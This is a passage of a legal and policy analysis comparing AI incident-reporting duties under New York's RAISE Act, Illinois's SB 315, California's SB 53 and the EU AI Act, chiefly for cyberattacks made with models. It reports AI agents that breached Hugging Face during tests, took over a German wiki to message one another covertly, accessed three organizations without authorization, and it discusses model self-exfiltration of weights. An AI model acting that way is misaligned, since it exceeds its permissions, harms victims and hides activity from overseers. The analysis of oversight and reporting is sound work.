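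The lawmakers thus kept the June bill's deadline, but it no longer applies to most of the incidents that bill would have covered. The June bill sent reports to the Attorney General and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, replaced the Attorney General as a recipient.

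### New York's new office and its rulemaking power

The office, called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), is still very new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September 2026, as Spangler (2026) reported in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*. According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), DIGIT opened a registration portal for large frontier developers on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the act and other AI safety laws, and said hiring was underway.

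Large frontier developers must register by 1 January and share the cost of running the system. Each must also name three contacts, the first of whom is responsible for receiving official inquiries. This contact could help officials who want to know more after an attack, because the initial report can be as brief as one under California's law.

Section 1429 of the RAISE Act also lets DIGIT adopt rules to implement the act and consider further reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including "post-critical safety incident information". This rulemaking power may prove the most important difference from California, where Cal OES has no general power to add reporting requirements.

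That language seems broad enough to allow a rule requiring a second, more detailed report. DIGIT could ask how an attacker got past the developer's safeguards, what technical traces the attacker left, and what the developer changed afterwards. The Attorney General could probably enforce such a rule against a large developer, because the penalty section covers failure to transmit a document required under the act.

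DIGIT is much less likely to be able to use this power to require reports of ordinary misuse. The act's list of possible requirements is expressly not exhaustive, which helps DIGIT's case. But the legislature defined a critical safety incident narrowly and dropped unauthorized use from the law, so a developer would have a strong argument that a regulation could not put it back. A request for yearly totals of accounts banned for hacking would be easier to defend, because it would add information without changing what counts as an incident.

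### Illinois's two recipients and its audits

Illinois's SB 315, which passed both chambers of the legislature, has definitions that closely mirror those in the New York and California laws. Its reporting deadline follows New York's and is one-fifth as long as California's.

In Illinois, a developer must send its report to both the Attorney General and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The Attorney General, the only official who can sue for a penalty, therefore learns of an incident directly. In New York, DIGIT only has to consider passing a report on to the Attorney General. Illinois and California also encourage developers to report incidents involving models below the compute threshold, but New York's act has no such provision.

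Some of the Illinois duties begin later. Large developers need not publish a frontier AI framework under the Illinois act until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Until then, Illinois cannot penalize a company for breaking a promise about incident response made in an Illinois framework.

Yearly audits also begin in 2028. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, and the developer must give the auditor access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

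The Illinois act does not make clear whether auditors must check that a developer reported its incidents. The audit covers compliance with section 10, on frameworks and transparency, while the duty to report incidents is in section 15. Yet section 17, on federal alternatives, refers to audits of "critical safety incident reporting" equivalent to those the act requires, which suggests that the Illinois audits include it. Even if the audit covers only section 10, an auditor would have to look at incident response, because that section requires a developer to comply with its framework, and the framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. An auditor could therefore find an attack that the developer had wrongly decided not to report. The act does not expressly require the auditor to tell the state about it separately, though a material failure to follow the framework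 should appear in the audit report.

Illinois also protects employees who tell the state about violations, including a developer's failure to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees there must rely on the state's general employment law.

### Who else may see a report

DIGIT may pass a report to "other governmental entities", a phrase not limited to New York, so it could send one to Cal OES or a federal agency. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, argues that an existing platform for financial regulators could give states a secure way to exchange such reports. New York exempts the reports it transmits from its public-records law, but a copy held by another state would be subject to that state's law.

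Illinois is more restrictive about sharing reports. Its agency and Attorney General may send them to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which most naturally means Illinois agencies. Like California's officials, they must first "strongly consider" the risks of sharing, a step that New York makes optional. Neither law expressly authorizes officials to send a report to the attacker's victims or to other AI companies.

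All three states let a developer follow an approved federal standard instead of the state's reporting rules, but the terms differ. New York would still receive incident reports, because the developer must send DIGIT a copy of each federal report when it sends the original. California and Illinois could lose their direct reports. Only Illinois requires the federal standard to include independent audits comparable to those in Illinois law.

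### Penalties, exemptions and reach

In all three states, the penalties for failing to report apply only to large frontier developers. A developer that failed to report two incidents would face at most $2 million in penalties in California and $4 million in each of the other states. If it failed to report one incident to all three states, and this was its first violation in each, the penalties would total at most $3 million. That is less than 0.6 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company in the category.

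New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state to the extent that they are doing academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research computing consortium. These exemptions will rarely matter for cyber misuse, since attackers usually use commercial models.

New York's territorial limit could matter more, because the act applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". A developer deploys a model by making it available to others, so any commercial model that New Yorkers can use should qualify, but a model that a company keeps for internal use may not. Narayan points out that most of the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had not released.

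If a company trained and tested such a model entirely in Texas, and the model then attacked a bank in Manhattan, the company could argue that New York's act did not apply. The state's best answer would be that an agent running commands on the bank's computers was "operating" at least partly in New York. Illinois would not need that argument, because its reporting section has no territorial limit.

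## What must be reported in the European Union?

The EU AI Act obliges developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents", and its definition covers many attacks that the three American state laws leave out. A single death can qualify, and human supervision of the model makes no difference. An earlier example described a gang that oversaw an agent while it stole $2 billion from a payment company. None of the three states would require a report of that theft, but the EU act probably would if it covered the model the gang used.

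The duty to report is binding, but the act gives little detail on how to carry it out. The deadlines and required contents of a report come from the code of practice, which companies sign voluntarily.

### The binding duty

Article 55(1)(c) requires a developer to track and document serious incidents and report "relevant information" about them to the AI Office "without undue delay". The developer must also report possible corrective measures and inform national authorities "as appropriate". The article sets no deadline in days. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the act, shows that the amending law of July 2026 changed neither this duty nor the definition of a serious incident.

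The duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which can perform a wide range of tasks and match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The ten thousand chips in the earlier example would reach that total in under 12 days. A developer can argue to the Commission that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can add models below the threshold to the category. The developer's revenue and location don't matter, as long as it offers the model in the EU.

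In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with incidents, the experts who led its drafting wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to update it.

A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk must still report the serious incidents it learns of, though it may hear of few. The act exempts some open-source models from its general documentation rules, but not those with systemic risk.

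Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the EU market before 2 August 2025. The drafters' July 2025 statement gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of models with systemic risk. All three were already on the market, so their developers could argue that they do not yet have to report an attack in which someone used one of them.

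### Models that are not yet on the market

The act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its developer places it on the market. This exemption rarely matters for misuse by customers, who normally use released models, but it could exclude an attack that a model initiates during a test. The Hugging Face breach raises this problem because the model chiefly responsible was unreleased, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes.

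This exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. An agent that breaks out of an isolated test environment does not fit that description well. Article 55 gives the Commission a better argument because it requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's "development". Signatories of the code also commit to reporting incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", and the code's opening recital includes development before release in that lifecycle. However, a voluntary code cannot extend the act, so a company could still dispute that the law required a report.

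Legal commentators disagree about how broadly the act applies. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach but that similar future incidents may not be reportable.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under the European Commission's *Article 3*, the official text of the act's definitions, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to at least one of four outcomes:

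- a person dies or suffers serious harm to their health
- critical infrastructure suffers a disruption that is both serious and irreversible
- someone infringes an obligation in EU law that is meant to protect fundamental rights
- property or the environment suffers serious harm

The definition does not mention misuse, but the wording of the rules suggests that misuse can qualify. The word "incident" would add little if only malfunctions counted. The code also requires reports to describe any circumvention of the developer's safeguards, which would make little sense if misuse were excluded. A developer could still argue that nothing malfunctions when a model does what a criminal asks, and that the crime is the criminal's doing and not an incident "of an AI system".

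A model is one component of an AI system, such as a chatbot or an agent. If a customer builds an agent on a developer's model and a criminal uses that agent in an attack, the incident involves the customer's system. The model's developer should still report it, because Article 55 does not restrict the duty to systems the developer built.

The requirement that a disruption be irreversible excludes many attacks on infrastructure. If hackers black out a city for two days, the disruption is serious but reversible. The attack would qualify only if it also had another listed outcome, such as a patient's death or the destruction of expensive equipment.

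The definition does not specify where the harm must occur. A death in Canada would fit its wording, but a developer could point out that Article 1 describes the act's purpose as protection against harmful effects "in the Union".

### "Directly or indirectly"

The European definition sets no minimum for how much the model must contribute to the harm, whereas California counts a catastrophe only if the model would "materially contribute" to it. Suppose a criminal asks a model to write a deceptive email and a hospital employee opens it. The criminal gets into the network and locks the hospital's files, an ambulance has to go elsewhere, and the patient in it dies. The email led indirectly to the death, so the case appears to meet the European definition.

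The developer could argue, as it could in California, that the criminal would have managed without the model, but the act does not specify how small or remote a model's contribution can be and still require a report. On the widest reading, developers would have to report a great deal of ordinary cybercrime, most of it involving help that a search engine or word processor could also have given. The code eases this problem slightly, because signatories commit to putting resources into incident reporting in proportion to the incident's severity and their model's degree of involvement. Severity also determines how detailed a report must be.

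### Data theft and espionage

Many attackers copy information without breaking anything or hurting anyone. The definition does not mention data theft or espionage, so such an attack meets it only if it infringes obligations that protect fundamental rights or seriously harms property.

Suppose thieves use an agent to copy the medical records of two million patients from a German insurer. EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) imposes obligations to protect that right. It is less clear who infringed those obligations. The insurer may not have, because the GDPR requires only appropriate security, and even well-defended companies suffer break-ins. The thieves had no lawful basis for handling the records, which looks like an infringement, although the GDPR may not apply to every thief outside the EU. The AI Act does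 not specify whose infringement counts, so the thieves' conduct is probably enough.

The European Commission's draft guidance on a different duty gives this reading some support. Under Article 73, providers of "high-risk" AI systems, such as certain systems used in hiring or lending, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, a summary of the guidance, gives privacy violations as an example of an incident involving fundamental rights. The guidance does not cover Article 55, but both articles rely on the same definition of "serious incident".

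The fundamental-rights category also lacks the word "serious", which appears in the other three. Read literally, it would cover the theft of one person's home address. The Commission may not want reports of such small thefts. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* describes the law as not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be.

Espionage is harder to classify. Spies who copy a ministry's emails will almost certainly take personal data, so the reasoning about the insurer applies. If they copy only the design files for a jet engine, the developer could argue that they did not harm the manufacturer's property, because the manufacturer still has the designs. The manufacturer would reply that the designs were valuable largely because they were secret. SB 53 expressly includes intangible property, but the AI Act does not define "property". An espionage campaign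 that takes only technical secrets may therefore not be reportable, even if it greatly benefits a rival state.

### The code's deadlines

Commitment 9 of the code sets a deadline for the first report according to what the model's involvement led to.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
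| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. The company need only suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that the model caused the result, not prove it. The code allows later reports in exceptional circumstances but does not define them.

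These deadlines range from one day shorter than New York's and Illinois's 72 hours to the same length as California's 15 days.

### Does the five-day deadline cover attacks made with a model?

The code describes the five-day class as "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Self-exfiltration means a model copies its own weights out of the developer's secure storage.

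On one reading, this class covers only breaches of the developer's own security. Theft of weights is such a breach, and the "cyberattacks" mentioned next to it could be attacks on the model or the servers that run it. In Article 55 and the code's commitment on security, cybersecurity means the protection that developers must give their models.

The broader reading, which includes attacks on third parties, fits the text better. The deadline applies when the model's involvement "directly or indirectly" led to the breach. That wording describes an agent breaking into a hospital more naturally than a thief breaking into the developer's servers. The code also lists offensive cyber capabilities as a possible source of systemic risk, and it is meant to be interpreted in light of its aim of reducing such risks. An attack that a criminal carries out with a model should therefore fall into the five-day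 class.

The act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches, and the code's glossary gives the act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation. A breach therefore probably has to lead to one of the act's four outcomes before a signatory must report it. If so, the code's five-day deadline for breaches only shortens the time allowed to report those outcomes. For example, a company would normally have 15 days to report serious harm to property, but only five if the harm resulted from a hack.

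This makes it unclear whether a company must report the theft of its weights. A thief who has copied the weights but not yet used them has not injured anyone or disrupted any infrastructure. The developer might count the theft as serious harm to its own property, though it still has the model. Alternatively, signatories may have promised to report more than the act requires, since the code's mention of weights would otherwise have little effect. Even then, a company that broke the promise might escape a fine, because the Commission can fine companies for infringing the act but not for breaking the code alone.

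### Updates, final reports and near misses

After the first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. An incident counts as resolved once the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the systemic risk, even if the attacker is still free.

Suppose a company learns on 5 May 2027 that someone used its model to break into a hospital and that a patient died as a result. The five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach comes before the ten-day deadline for a death, so the first report is due on 10 May. If the company reports that day, its first update is due by 7 June. If it resolves the incident on 1 July, it must also file a final report by 30 August, whereas California requires only one report.

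A failed attack is not a serious incident, but the AI Office may still learn of it. Under the code, a developer must give the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time it releases a model, explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The developer must update that explanation if it has reasonable grounds to believe that later events, such as near misses, have materially undermined it. If engineers stopped an agent moments before it wrecked a power station, the developer might have to revise its Model Report and send the new version to the AI Office within five business days of confirming the update.

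### What a report must contain

Signatories must supply nine kinds of information, seven of them in the first report. California requires four.

| Information | EU code | California |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | First report: start and end | Date of the incident |
| Harm and victims | First report | No separate item |
| Chain of events | First report | Short, plain statement |
| Model involved | First report | No separate item |
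| Material showing the model's role | First report | Not required |
| Developer's response | First report | Not required |
| Recommendations to authorities | First report | Not required |
| Root cause, including the inputs used and any safeguards that failed | By the final report | Not required |
| Related patterns, such as near misses | By the final report | Not required |
| Why the incident meets the legal definition | No separate item | Required |
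| Whether it involved internal use of a model | No separate item | Required |

The European report is much more useful than California's for preventing the next attack. Its root-cause analysis must cover the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any way around the safeguards, so another developer's engineers could learn from it if they were allowed to see it. California's report might not contain any of this. Neither the code's list nor California's expressly requires the attacker's name, although the attacker's prompts could reveal it. The code lets companies redact reports where other EU law, including data protection law, requires it.

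Companies need to provide only what they know, but they must note what is missing. They must also keep their documentation for at least five years.

The code requires signatories to look for incidents as well as report them. They must review police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and must tell users and business customers how to report incidents. A developer could then learn the result of an attack that it saw only in part. For example, its logs may show an agent entering a hospital's network, and a news story may report that a patient died.

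On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a template for reporting serious incidents whose fields follow Commitment 9, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. The law firm act legal points out in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the form has no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. Under the code, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal thinks it remains to be seen whether that will hold in practice. A report that describes how a criminal got past the safeguards could help the Commission show that they were inadequate.

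Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. The act's confidentiality rules do not affect the authorities' existing rights and obligations to issue warnings. The AI Office therefore has more room to warn others than SB 53 expressly gives Cal OES, but these rules do not require the AI Office to contact a victim.

### Signatories and other companies

OpenAI has signed the whole code. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft also signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the reporting commitment, and Meta declined to sign.

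According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the code have less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in another way. However, adherence to the code is not "conclusive evidence" that a company has met its obligations. A signatory could meet every deadline and still violate Article 55 by leaving out relevant information.

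A company that has not signed has the same binding duty to report. It must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", such as its own procedure for finding, recording and reporting incidents. It does not have to adopt the five-day deadline, but if it took a month to report a hack, it would have to explain why that was not an undue delay when its competitors had promised to report within days.

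Companies may rely on the code until the EU publishes a technical specification called a harmonized standard. Companies that follow the standard would be legally presumed to comply.

### Fines and investigations

Only the Commission can enforce these duties, and it does so through the AI Office. Its main enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began to apply to new models. It can now demand documents and information, test a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the market.

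The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the maximum for any company with turnover above €500 million. A company with turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, hundreds of times California's $1 million maximum for one violation. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must hear the company's side and find that it acted intentionally or negligently. In setting the amount, the Commission must consider the company's commitments under the code.

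Article 93 lets the Commission ask a company to take measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the duty to report. The Commission can still fine a company for failing to report, since its fining power covers all the relevant provisions of the act. But this apparent gap may make it harder to demand a missing report before beginning the slower process of imposing a fine. The Commission could seek much the same facts through an information request, and a company that ignores one also risks a fine.

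The amending law of July 2026 expanded the AI Office's powers over some AI systems and delayed many of the rules on high-risk systems. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the Commission gained the power to fine model developers.

### The first reports and inquiries

In September 2026, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about its agents' takeover of a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web describes it as the first serious incident report since the Commission's enforcement powers began. The agents had used the site for two months to pass messages to one another in about 18,000 posts. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has published the report.

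It is unclear whether the law required OpenAI to file the report. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so the episode does not obviously meet the definition of a serious incident. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, would not say when the report arrived. If the duty applied, the date would matter, because the takeover happened in the spring and Reuters found that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks before the company commented publicly. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and a system that relies on developers to report incidents works poorly if developers do not notice them.

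OpenAI did not file a formal report about another episode, the RubyGems incident, named after a repository of software packages. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced that the AI Office had requested information on security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. The requests went to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and to Anthropic over a model's unauthorized access to three organizations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews article. The AI Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient.

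Both cases concern attacks that agents carried out during tests. They may settle whether the act covers unreleased models, but they will not show how the Commission treats a developer that finds a customer using its model to break into a hospital or steal medical records. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission was questioning the two companies and that civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement of the act.

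## When has a developer discovered an attack?

Every reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of an incident. The laws describe that moment differently, and none specifies who at the company has to know.

### What counts as knowledge

In California, the time limit for reporting starts when a developer "discovers" a critical safety incident. Route Fifty interprets this as requiring a report only when an incident has definitively taken place. A developer probably doesn't need to understand the whole incident first, because the act lets it amend its report when it learns more. But a strong suspicion is probably not enough.

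The reasonable-belief test in New York and Illinois is easier to meet. Once a company has learned the relevant facts, it cannot delay the deadline by putting off a decision. But a company that never read its logs has not learned those facts, and Section 1422 of New York's General Business Law, set out in the New York State Senate's *Reporting* (2026), does not mention facts that a developer should have known. Illinois's test has the same limit.

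Under the EU code, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, the reporting period starts when signatories "become aware of the involvement of their model in the incident". This wording is hard to apply when a company sees the attack before it learns of the harm. Suppose an analyst watches an agent break into a hospital on 3 May, a patient dies as a result on 5 May, and the company learns of the death on 20 May. A strict official might count the five days for a cybersecurity breach from the death, making the report due before the company knew of it. It makes more sense to count from 20 May, because a company can't be aware of its model's involvement in a serious incident without knowing that the incident occurred. If newspapers had covered the death on 6 May, though, the AI Office could ask why the company took two weeks to notice.

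### Whose knowledge counts

Developers find most misuse with classifiers, programs that score requests and responses for signs of forbidden activity. A flag from a classifier probably does not count as discovering an attack. Many flags are false alarms, partly because hired security testers and attackers may ask a model for the same things. If the developer's software then bans the account automatically, the developer will find it harder to claim that it knew nothing, but it may still not know whether anyone was harmed.

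Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, so the reporting period could start when an analyst at the developer reads the relevant exchanges with the model, even if no manager hears about them for a week.

Lawyers usually decide whether an incident meets the legal definition. A company could argue that, under California's wording, it discovers a "critical safety incident" only when its lawyers decide that the incident qualifies as one. This argument is weak because it would let a company postpone its reporting deadline by delaying the legal review.

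The laws also leave open whether a developer has discovered an attack if an AI agent investigates a flag and writes up the attack in detail, but no employee opens the file. The file might contain everything needed for a reasonable belief. A court could decide that the company knows what it assigned the software to find out, or that it knows only what its employees know.

### From a flag to a confirmed attack

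None of the legal reporting deadlines starts at a specific step in the developer's investigation, such as the detection, review or account ban that Anthropic describes.

Suppose a criminal directs an AI agent to attack a group of hospitals and leaves it unsupervised. Assume that the developer has signed the EU code, the risk was foreseeable, the attack is a single incident, and a catastrophic risk materializes only when more than 50 people have died or been seriously injured.

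| Date | What happens | Clock that starts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A classifier flags the account | None |
| 2 March | An analyst sees that the agent has shut down hospital computers, but knows of no injuries or lasting damage | None |
| 3 March | The developer bans the account | None |
| 9 March | The developer reads that a patient died because of the shutdown | EU code |
| 20 March | Health officials announce 55 deaths and serious injuries | New York and Illinois, and probably California |
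| 2 April | The developer's lawyers conclude that the attack meets the legal definition | California, on the reading that most favors the developer |

The developer understood the attack by 2 March, but the state reporting deadlines did not start running until 18 days later. Everything it learned after that came from other people, because it could no longer observe the attacker once it had banned the account. None of the deadlines depended on who the attacker was, so a developer cannot delay a report until it has identified the attacker.

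### Customers whose data the developer does not keep

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data extortion as examples when explaining why the company began in June 2026 to keep prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days. By default, no staff can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. If the automated systems miss an attack and a victim reports it with evidence on day 40, Anthropic may no longer have the data to check that evidence.

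The 30-day rule changed the terms for businesses with "zero data retention", under which the developer does not keep their prompts or the model's responses. The rule does not cover Anthropic's less capable models, which eligible businesses can still use without leaving a record. Those include the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that attackers used in all the cyber cases in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report.

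Many companies, especially in regulated industries, objected to data retention, and both leading American developers responded with systems that look for patterns without showing the content to the developers' staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed one in August. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity unless the customer chooses to share more. That may be enough for OpenAI to suspend an account, but not to identify the victim or determine whether the attack worked. OpenAI could therefore receive dozens of severe alerts without learning enough to form a reasonable belief that a reportable incident had occurred.

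Anthropic's version can leave even more of the work to the customer. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that customers can store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and receive flags directly, with no review by Anthropic's employees required. Customers then investigate the alerts internally (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*). The system entered public beta in November (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*).

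This means that the company that discovers an attack usually has no duty to report it, whereas the developer does. If a bank's security team found that an employee had used Claude to break into a competitor, the state AI laws would not require the bank to report it, and Anthropic might never find out.

OpenAI makes one exception to zero retention. The law requires it to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so when its systems flag an image as possible material of this kind, it keeps the image for staff to review and report. A developer can therefore offer zero retention and still meet a reporting duty if it builds in an exception. OpenAI describes no similar exception for cyberattacks.

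### Models that other companies sell

Many businesses buy access to a model through a cloud company instead of its developer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers Claude and other models through its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS normally keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days and may have its own staff review what the classifiers flag, but it does not share this data with Anthropic, the developer. When Fable 5 first appeared, customers had to agree to let Anthropic receive their prompts and outputs, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026).

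If an AWS reviewer now finds an attack, that probably does not count as discovery by Anthropic. AWS would not have to report the attack under the state laws either, because a frontier developer must report only incidents involving its own models.

A prosecutor could still argue that AWS's knowledge counts as the developer's. AWS's *Data retention* notes that some developers require Amazon to conduct human review as a condition of access to their models. AWS might then be acting as the developer's agent, and courts often attribute an agent's knowledge to the company it works for. The argument would be stronger if the contract required AWS to tell the developer what it found.

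### Stolen keys and divided attacks

A customer's software identifies itself to a model with a code called an API key. Anthropic's September report describes a group that used a customer's stolen key for about three weeks, and a hacktivist who ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. In the developer's records, this activity appears under the name of the key's rightful owner. No reporting deadline depends on who the attacker is, so this mistake does not excuse a late report, but it can delay anyone from realizing that there is something to report.

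Fraudulent resellers also make it harder to tell which developer's model was used in an attack. One reseller described in the same report claimed to sell cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. If one of those customers had carried out an attack and later confessed to using Claude, investigators would have contacted the wrong developer.

Attackers can also spread their work across multiple accounts or several companies' models. Another group stole keys for more than one developer's models from a single vendor. In an attack like this, each developer might see only a fragment, which could look harmless by itself. The harm thresholds apply to the whole incident, so several developers could each materially contribute to a catastrophe without any of them knowing enough to recognize it.

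### Open-weight models

A developer that publishes its model's weights has no logs from other people's copies, so it usually has to learn of an attack from someone else, such as a victim or the police. Even then, it may be hard to tell which model the attacker used. A victim's computers may record the commands that an agent ran, but they don't normally record which model wrote them.

Some people run open-weight models on a cloud company's machines, where the host could in principle look for misuse. But AWS exempts OpenAI's open-weight models from the retention rule it applies to flagged traffic on OpenAI's other models.

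### Losses that only victims know

A developer with complete logs might still not know whether an attack was reportable. Most of the legal definitions depend on deaths, injuries or financial losses, which happen outside the developer's systems.

Anthropic reported, for example, that one group took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Neither figure measures the cost of the theft, which would include repairs, lost business, legal claims and perhaps a ransom. The victim might not know the total for months. For some other effects, Anthropic relied on claims by the attackers, who have a strong incentive to exaggerate when they are trying to extort money. The group claimed, for instance, that it could control electric car chargers in people's homes.

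Victims, by contrast, can add up their losses but may not know that the attacker used AI, or whose model it was. Someone therefore has to connect the losses to the developer's model before a state duty based on a billion dollars of damage can arise. Anthropic says that it contacted victims in this case, so a developer can sometimes make that connection, but the state reporting sections do not require it to ask victims what they lost. If a victim reported its losses to the authorities and officials passed the figures on to the developer, the reporting deadline could start to run, but the laws do not require officials to pass them on.

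### Does any law require a developer to look?

The state reporting sections do not require developers to search for incidents. California comes closest, because large developers must publish and follow frameworks that cover how they identify incidents. But the law sets no minimum, so a developer might well comply by committing only to review complaints from the public.

The EU act goes further because it requires developers to track serious incidents, which is hard to do without looking for them. According to act legal, the European Commission considers it essential to set up this tracking before an incident occurs, because the relevant information is often scattered and easily lost by the time a company learns of the harm.

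The code lists ways to monitor a model after its release, including watching public forums and known malware, offering anonymous reporting channels, collecting information about users who break the rules, and logging inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy. Signatories must consider these methods but do not have to adopt any particular one, so the code does not require a developer to keep customers' conversations. However, developers must monitor how their models behave in their own products, such as chatbots.

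The code's requirements to review outside sources and invite reports matter most for open-weight and resold models, where the developer has little other evidence of an attack.

### Does the duty reward ignorance?

A company that must report only what it knows can reduce its reporting by learning less. Arnold and Llerena argue that when a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment but the law sets no minimum standard for it, a company has a reason to do the assessment badly or not at all. The same reasoning applies to monitoring. A developer that reads its logs carefully may have to report more incidents than a competitor that deletes them.

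This incentive is probably weak for now. Few attacks meet the state definitions, so a developer would avoid very few reports by not looking for attacks, and it would lose its best means of protecting its customers and its reputation. Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule five months after SB 53 took effect, even though the rule gave it more chances to discover reportable incidents and many customers disliked it. The later move to customer-held data did reduce what developers' staff can see, but both companies said the reason was their customers' need for confidentiality, and there is no public evidence that either wanted to avoid reports. The incentive would become stronger if legislatures made more attacks reportable without also requiring companies to look for them.

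Under the doctrine of willful blindness, American courts may treat a person who strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it as knowing it. The doctrine could apply to a manager who told an analyst to stop reading just as the evidence became alarming, but it is much less likely to apply to a company that decided years earlier not to keep logs in order to protect privacy. No court has yet applied it to SB 53.

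Arnold and Llerena propose that legislatures set minimum requirements, so that a company gains nothing by being careless. Legislatures could also let companies combine and anonymize their reports, so that a company is not singled out for punishment when it finds a problem. Combined reports would suit routine misuse better than a serious attack, where officials need to know which model was involved.

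As a minimum, a state could require each developer to run a channel where victims and cloud companies can report attacks, and to have a person review every report within a fixed time. The company would then have learned the facts, so the reporting period could begin under New York's test. This requirement would not involve reading more private conversations, which would raise constitutional problems if a state ordered it.

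## Would the known attacks have had to be reported?

Developers have not publicly described any attack that clearly meets the states' definition of a critical safety incident. Several of the attacks they have described probably meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, which includes smaller harms and applies whether or not a person supervised the model. Reports to Cal OES are confidential, so California may have received some about attacks that remain secret.

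Some of these results are hypothetical because the attacks happened before the reporting duties took effect. California's duty began too late for the misuse that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, and New York's and Illinois's have not begun. The EU's duty took effect on 2 August 2025 but does not yet cover models that were already on the market by then. The state results also assume that each model exceeded the compute threshold, which isn't certain for Claude.

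### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into other organizations' networks. The company's November 2025 report attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

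Anthropic spent the next ten days investigating the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organizations and shared information with authorities. It published a report on 13 November, about two months after detecting the activity. No American AI law required any of these steps at the time.

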